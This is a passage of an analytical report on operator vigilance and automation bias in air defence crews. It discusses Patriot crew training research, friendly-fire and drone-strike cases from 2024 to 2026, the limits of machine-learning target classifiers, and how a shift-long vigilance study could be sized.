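Sharpe and Tyndall cite advice from research on security cameras that people should do most of the monitoring when a lot is happening and leave quiet periods to the computer. This uses human judgement where it is most valuable, but gives operators little reason to follow the scene before they are needed. An air defence crew may have to do the opposite, since it needs automation most when many missiles arrive at once.

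A quiet shift is therefore a good time to give some work back to the operator. For ten minutes in every hour, the operator could classify tracks without seeing the computer's answers, then compare the two sets of classifications. This would give the operator practice, feedback and some knowledge of the current air picture. The added danger is confusion over which tasks the operator is doing and which the computer is doing. Drzymala and colleagues warn that operators who fail to return to the correct mode after a change can misread the situation. Some of the soldiers they interviewed thought that not knowing the mode could end in fratricide, as it may have in 2003. Limiting the exercise to classification and leaving the firing mode unchanged would reduce this risk.

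### Training Patriot crews to supervise

Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators to find out what supervising the system requires. They identified six key skills: vigilance, decision-making, interpretation, situational awareness, operating the system and working as a crew. They found vigilance hard to train outside a deployment because soldiers rarely do the long periods of monitoring it requires before they reach a theatre of war.

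The soldiers also ranked eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. Not fully understanding how the system works averaged 6.9. Automation bias, or accepting the system's recommendations uncritically, averaged only 3.0. Most soldiers said their training had stressed the consequences of such errors so heavily that they would not just defer to the computer. The low ranking could mean that the Army has corrected the unquestioning trust of 2003, or that crews still underestimate the bias. The warrant officers who specialise in the system worried about it more than others did, and experienced personnel thought it could grow as vigilance faded over a long shift. The groups were too small for firm comparisons.

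The researchers proposed seven training measures:

- standard measures of supervisory skill, so that crews receive feedback on more than whether they hit the target;
- teaching why the system behaves as it does, including its limitations;
- teaching early on how the crew fits into the wider command;
- practice in working out the indirect consequences of an action;
- training in teamwork and sharing out tasks;
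- training in which information a crew needs to understand the situation, and where it comes from;
- teaching crew members one another's roles before they deploy.

Several of these measures could make the other remedies more practical, although none is a vigilance drill. For example, crew members who know one another's jobs can relieve each other more easily, and operators who know the system's limitations know better which classifications to question. Drzymala and colleagues based the measures on interviews and observation, and did not test whether they improved detection.

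A realistic vigilance drill would have to last most of a shift and contain perhaps one wrong classification, so a day's training would produce a single result for each crew, noticed or missed. Adding more errors would produce more results per day and give crews better practice in recognising them, but the drill would no longer test whether a crew can stay alert when almost nothing happens. Sharpe and Tyndall cite research on elite military personnel in which even intensive training did not enable people to stay highly vigilant indefinitely.

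## Air defence crews on alert, 2022–2026

### A watch with drones in it

In 2004 General Vane described air defence as almost a whole day of boredom followed by a minute of panic, but crews in the Middle East have recently had less boredom. In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's vice chief, referred to two years of sustained combat operations in the region. The United States and Israel then went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) records a lull after a ceasefire in April, with some strikes resuming within weeks. Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026) reports that Iran was still launching drones and missiles near the strait on 4 December, when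 an American F-16 pilot had to eject because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

If the threat lasts for months, Patriot operators on shifts of 12 to 24 hours can build up lost sleep from one shift to the next, and a ten-minute break will not make up for it. Navy investigators found strain on the Truman group's 2024–25 deployment, but their finding concerned the people who maintained an arresting wire, not those who watched the radar. The wire failed and an aircraft went into the sea. The investigators listed low manning among the causes and said the pace of combat operations had contributed.

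Cheap attack drones have made the watch harder in several ways. They are small and slow, so their echoes can resemble those of birds. A radar built to find aircraft normally discards slow echoes as clutter, and a crew that lowers the speed limit to catch drones gets the birds back as well. Drones can also fly low, which delays detection because the earth curves away beneath the radar beam. Over flat ground, a radar can first see a target at a distance of about

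distance in km = 4.1 × (√radar height + √target height),

with both heights in metres. A radar ten metres up can see an aircraft flying at 1,000 metres from about 140 km away, but a target at 15 metres from only 29 km. The next table shows how long that leaves before the target arrives, using round figures for speed.

| Target flying at 15 metres | Assumed speed | Longest possible warning |
|---|---|---|
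| Propeller-driven drone | 180 km/h | about 10 minutes |
| Jet-powered drone | 500 km/h | about 3½ minutes |
| Fighter aircraft | 900 km/h | about 2 minutes |

Hills, buildings and clutter shorten these times. Even so, a slow response to a propeller-driven drone may do little harm, because a crew with ten minutes could be as slow as the slowest responses in Thackray's radar experiment and still have time to act. Dismissing the drone after a prompt look is much worse, because the crew may then have no reason to look again.

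An operator who recognises a drone must also work out whose it is. The Congressional Research Service lists 81 US aircraft reported lost or damaged in operations against Iran, 49 of them uncrewed. Operators watching the Gulf therefore have to expect both friendly and hostile drones, in airspace that several countries' forces defend.

### Tower 22, January 2024

In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers and injured dozens more at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan that supported another outpost in Syria. Unnamed officials gave the first explanation a day later in The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*. They said that the hostile drone had arrived at the same time as a returning American surveillance drone, and that the defenders mistook it for the American one and did not immediately engage it.

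According to the military's initial assessment, which The Spokesman-Review carried, the drone may instead have flown too low for anyone to detect it, and the base had no weapon that could shoot one down. Its defenders had only electronic systems for disabling drones or throwing them off course.

These accounts imply different things about the operators. If they had a track and mistook it for the returning drone, a fresh operator could easily have made the same error, since a friendly drone was due. If the attacking drone never appeared on a screen, even a perfectly attentive operator could not have noticed it. Both accounts could be partly true if the drone appeared late and the operators had only moments to judge it.

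Small bases in the area also depended on others to keep watch. A soldier told The Intercept (2024) that outposts in Jordan, Syria and Iraq received outside warnings over a secure telephone system, and that troops sometimes passed them on by knocking on doors. Relaying a warning this way could take several of the ten minutes in the table before anyone reached a shelter.

The Army's later investigation criticised decisions that leaders had made before the attack, and faulted those at Tower 22 for failing to "visualize risk" (Stars and Stripes, 2025). But four months before the attack, Army Central, the headquarters above them, had refused the base a system that could shoot down drones. Stars and Stripes reasonably saw a contradiction in blaming the base for not foreseeing a danger that its superiors had not foreseen either. The family of one of the dead soldiers learned that four officers faced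 disciplinary action, according to Ammon News' *Report reveals failures behind attack on U.S. base in Jordan*.

None of these findings is a lapse of attention at a screen. The Army withheld over half of the investigation's more than 4,500 pages and redacted much of the rest, so outsiders have limited means of checking what the operators saw. An air defence official quoted in Defense Daily's *Army Taking Command And Control, Training, And Education Lessons* described an Army response that included better counter-drone training and improvements to command and control. The official also wanted several layers of defence whose systems could work together.

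### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The Navy's inquiry into the loss of one of its own fighters describes the console crews in more detail. On 22 December 2024 Houthi forces in Yemen fired drones and cruise missiles at the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Over about a minute, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, one of the carrier's escorts, fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets from the carrier, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The first missile hit its target, and the two aviators ejected. The second missed. The crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

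The jet that Gettysburg hit was carrying equipment to refuel other aircraft in flight. Its pilot assumed that the cruiser's missile was chasing a Houthi weapon until the missile turned towards the jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the cruiser had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, like those the Houthis had been firing. In the Patriot losses of 2003, a friendly aircraft also appeared to the defenders as a missile.

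But Gettysburg's captain had better information than the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the Navy's investigators judged the decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given what he knew. They found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team in the ship's combat information centre could not help him regain it. In its summary, the Navy describes part of this as a lack of "forceful backup", its term for crew members speaking up firmly when a superior is about to make a mistake.

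The summary also lists too little training with the rest of the carrier strike group and poor cohesion across the group as causes. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of 45 days, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Task & Purpose reports that this shortage of joint training made it harder for the cruiser and the carrier's aircraft to work together.

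Task & Purpose also reports faults in the ship's IFF equipment and in the system that shows where friendly units are. Defense-Aerospace relays one account that the identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. The figure does not include how long each breakdown lasted.

Breakdowns like these make a missing IFF reply weaker evidence that a track is hostile. Suppose that friendly aircraft answer 98 per cent of challenges and enemy missiles never answer. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If the ship's own equipment is also out of action a fifth of the time, and the crew cannot tell when, friendly aircraft will seem silent on about 22 per cent of challenges. Silence is then less than five times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. These figures are invented, but they show how a crew that has not adjusted to unreliable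 equipment can be far too confident that a silent track is hostile.

The Navy's summary lists neither fatigue nor time on watch among the causes, although the hour might suggest tiredness, as it did for the Patriot shootdowns. The cruiser fired at about 2.25 in the morning local time, converted from the Greenwich times in the article. The crew was also in the middle of an attack while the carrier was launching and recovering aircraft, which is closer to overload than to a quiet watch. Months of alert cannot have worn the crew down either, since the group had entered the Red Sea only about a week before, according to Janes.

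A shorter watch might not have prevented this shootdown. The relief operator would have had the same faulty equipment and the same lack of practice with the carrier's aircraft, and might have been no more ready to contradict the captain.

### Kuwait, March 2026

In Kuwait the two opposite errors of air defence happened within about a day of each other. On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, an Iranian drone hit Port Shuaiba and killed six American soldiers. Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026) reports that the drone was a jet-powered version of the Shahed, a one-way attack drone, and that an Army investigation found it had evaded the defences. The Army's heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages defends the handling of the attack, which the soldiers' families had criticised, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends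 handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* (2026). The word "evaded" leaves open whether the drone never appeared on a screen or was not recognised in time.

At 7:03 the next morning, Kuwaiti time, three American F-15E fighters went down over the country. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. No public evidence shows that the deaths at Port Shuaiba had made the defenders quicker to fire, and different forces may have been responsible in the two cases.

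Later evidence pointed to a fighter, although many readers had taken "air defences" to mean a missile battery on the ground and early rumours had named Patriot. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes bystanders' videos that appear to show a Kuwaiti F/A-18 close to one of the burning F-15Es. The videos had not been authenticated at the time, but Newdick thought them genuine. The damage also suggested a small missile fired from behind.

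Sources familiar with an initial report told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three aircraft. In June, Binnie (2026) still called this uncorroborated in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*. Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that, by late September, analysts' study of images indicated that an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's update of 5 October records three losses to friendly fire over Kuwait but does not identify the shooter. *Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft* (Abraham, 2026), published on 7 December, still attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences.

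These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a country's fighters are part of its air defences. A Kuwaiti F/A-18 most likely fired the missiles, but no official finding published so far confirms this.

No official finding has explained the mistake. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) points out that both types of aircraft carry IFF equipment, so it is unclear why the pilot did not identify the F-15Es before firing. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that an accidental launch might explain one loss but not three. He wondered whether a ground controller had directed the pilot to the wrong aircraft and the pilot had then "seen what he wanted to see", but he found even this hard to believe.

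On Iranian state television in June, three masked pilots said they had attacked a US base in northern Kuwait in two F-5 fighters, flying below 15 metres, and that the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15Es. A radar on the ground would have detected aircraft at that height about two minutes before they arrived. But the pilots said the raid took place on the second day of the war. If they meant 1 March local time, that was the day before the F-15Es were shot down.

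Laird gives a more general explanation in the opinion article *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, blaming the lack of a shared air picture among the coalition's forces. Laird also asserts that Kuwaiti operators tracking the aircraft on radar followed their procedures correctly, but gives no evidence for this, and assumes that a ground crew fired, which is probably wrong. The main argument could still hold if a fighter pilot fired, since a pilot who relies on a controller also relies on the controller's air picture.

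We can therefore learn little about console crews from the Kuwait losses. If a fighter pilot fired at close range, the decisive error may have happened in a cockpit within sight of the target rather than at a console. Nothing yet published about the incident supports a claim that anyone had been watching for too long.

### What AI-based classification leaves to the operator

After the loss of the Tornado, investigators could read Patriot's written criteria and see that they were too broad. A machine-learning classifier instead derives its criteria from many recorded examples. For instance, spinning propellers and flapping wings alter a radar echo differently, and software can learn to use that difference to tell drones from birds.

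Such software should save operators from inspecting thousands of birds, but it changes which errors they have to find. A classifier is most likely to fail on objects unlike those it was trained on. For example, one that has learned to recognise drones by their propellers may not recognise a jet-powered drone, though this is not meant to explain what happened at Port Shuaiba. To catch such errors, the operator would need to know what kinds of object the software was trained on, and the label on a track does not show this.

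Some errors would also never appear on the screen. An alert operator can question the label if a system displays a drone as a bird, but has no track to question if the system discards the echo as clutter. Displaying the discarded echoes would make these errors visible but give operators more to check. If there were 300 an hour, they would add five events a minute, which is slow by the standards of vigilance experiments. If there were 1,800 an hour, they would add 30 a minute, and Raja Parasuraman would expect operators to lose sensitivity at that rate if they had to judge each echo from memory.

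A third difficulty is that knowing what an object is does not tell an operator whose side it is on. Gettysburg's crew got the type of object wrong, so a better classifier could have helped if the captain had believed it. In the first account of Tower 22, the defenders knew that a drone was approaching but were wrong about who had sent it. Radar echoes are poor evidence of that, especially if both sides fly similar drones. Operators usually have to rely on IFF replies, flight plans or a telephone call to whoever is flying the friendly drone. An operator who sees a confident "drone" label may forget that the software has identified only the type of object, which is the easier task.

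A crew that has used one version of the software for months may have learned where it tends to go wrong. An update with a retrained classifier can remove those errors and introduce others, so the crew's experience becomes a less reliable guide even though the screen looks the same. Updates therefore make it harder to meet Bode and Watts's demand that operators know a system's weaknesses.

### Measuring a modern watch

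Recent experiments do not show how well crews cope with this work over a shift. Becker's search among drifting shapes lasted 24 minutes, and the simulated network watch lasted 12. Both used displays that changed continually, as an air defence picture does, but participants did not have to supervise a classifier or stop a weapon.

Ross Pigeau's 1995 NORAD study remains the closest to a real air defence watch, but its operators identified the aircraft themselves. No published study appears to have measured how often a crew notices a computer's wrong classifications throughout an operational shift.

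The number of observations such a study needs is large but not impossible. To have four chances in five of detecting a difference between two detection rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers need roughly

tracks in each period = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

If operators notice 80 per cent of wrong classifications at the start of a shift and 70 per cent at the end, the formula gives 290 planted tracks for each period. With one planted track an hour, each shift would supply two in its first two hours and two in its last two. The study would then need 145 shifts, or five from each of 29 operators. To detect a fall from 80 to 75 per cent, it would need about 545 shifts.

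The formula treats every track as independent, but one operator's results tend to be similar, so a real study would have to allow for differences between operators. It would also have to record how long each operator had slept, to separate the effect of the watch from the effect of lost sleep.
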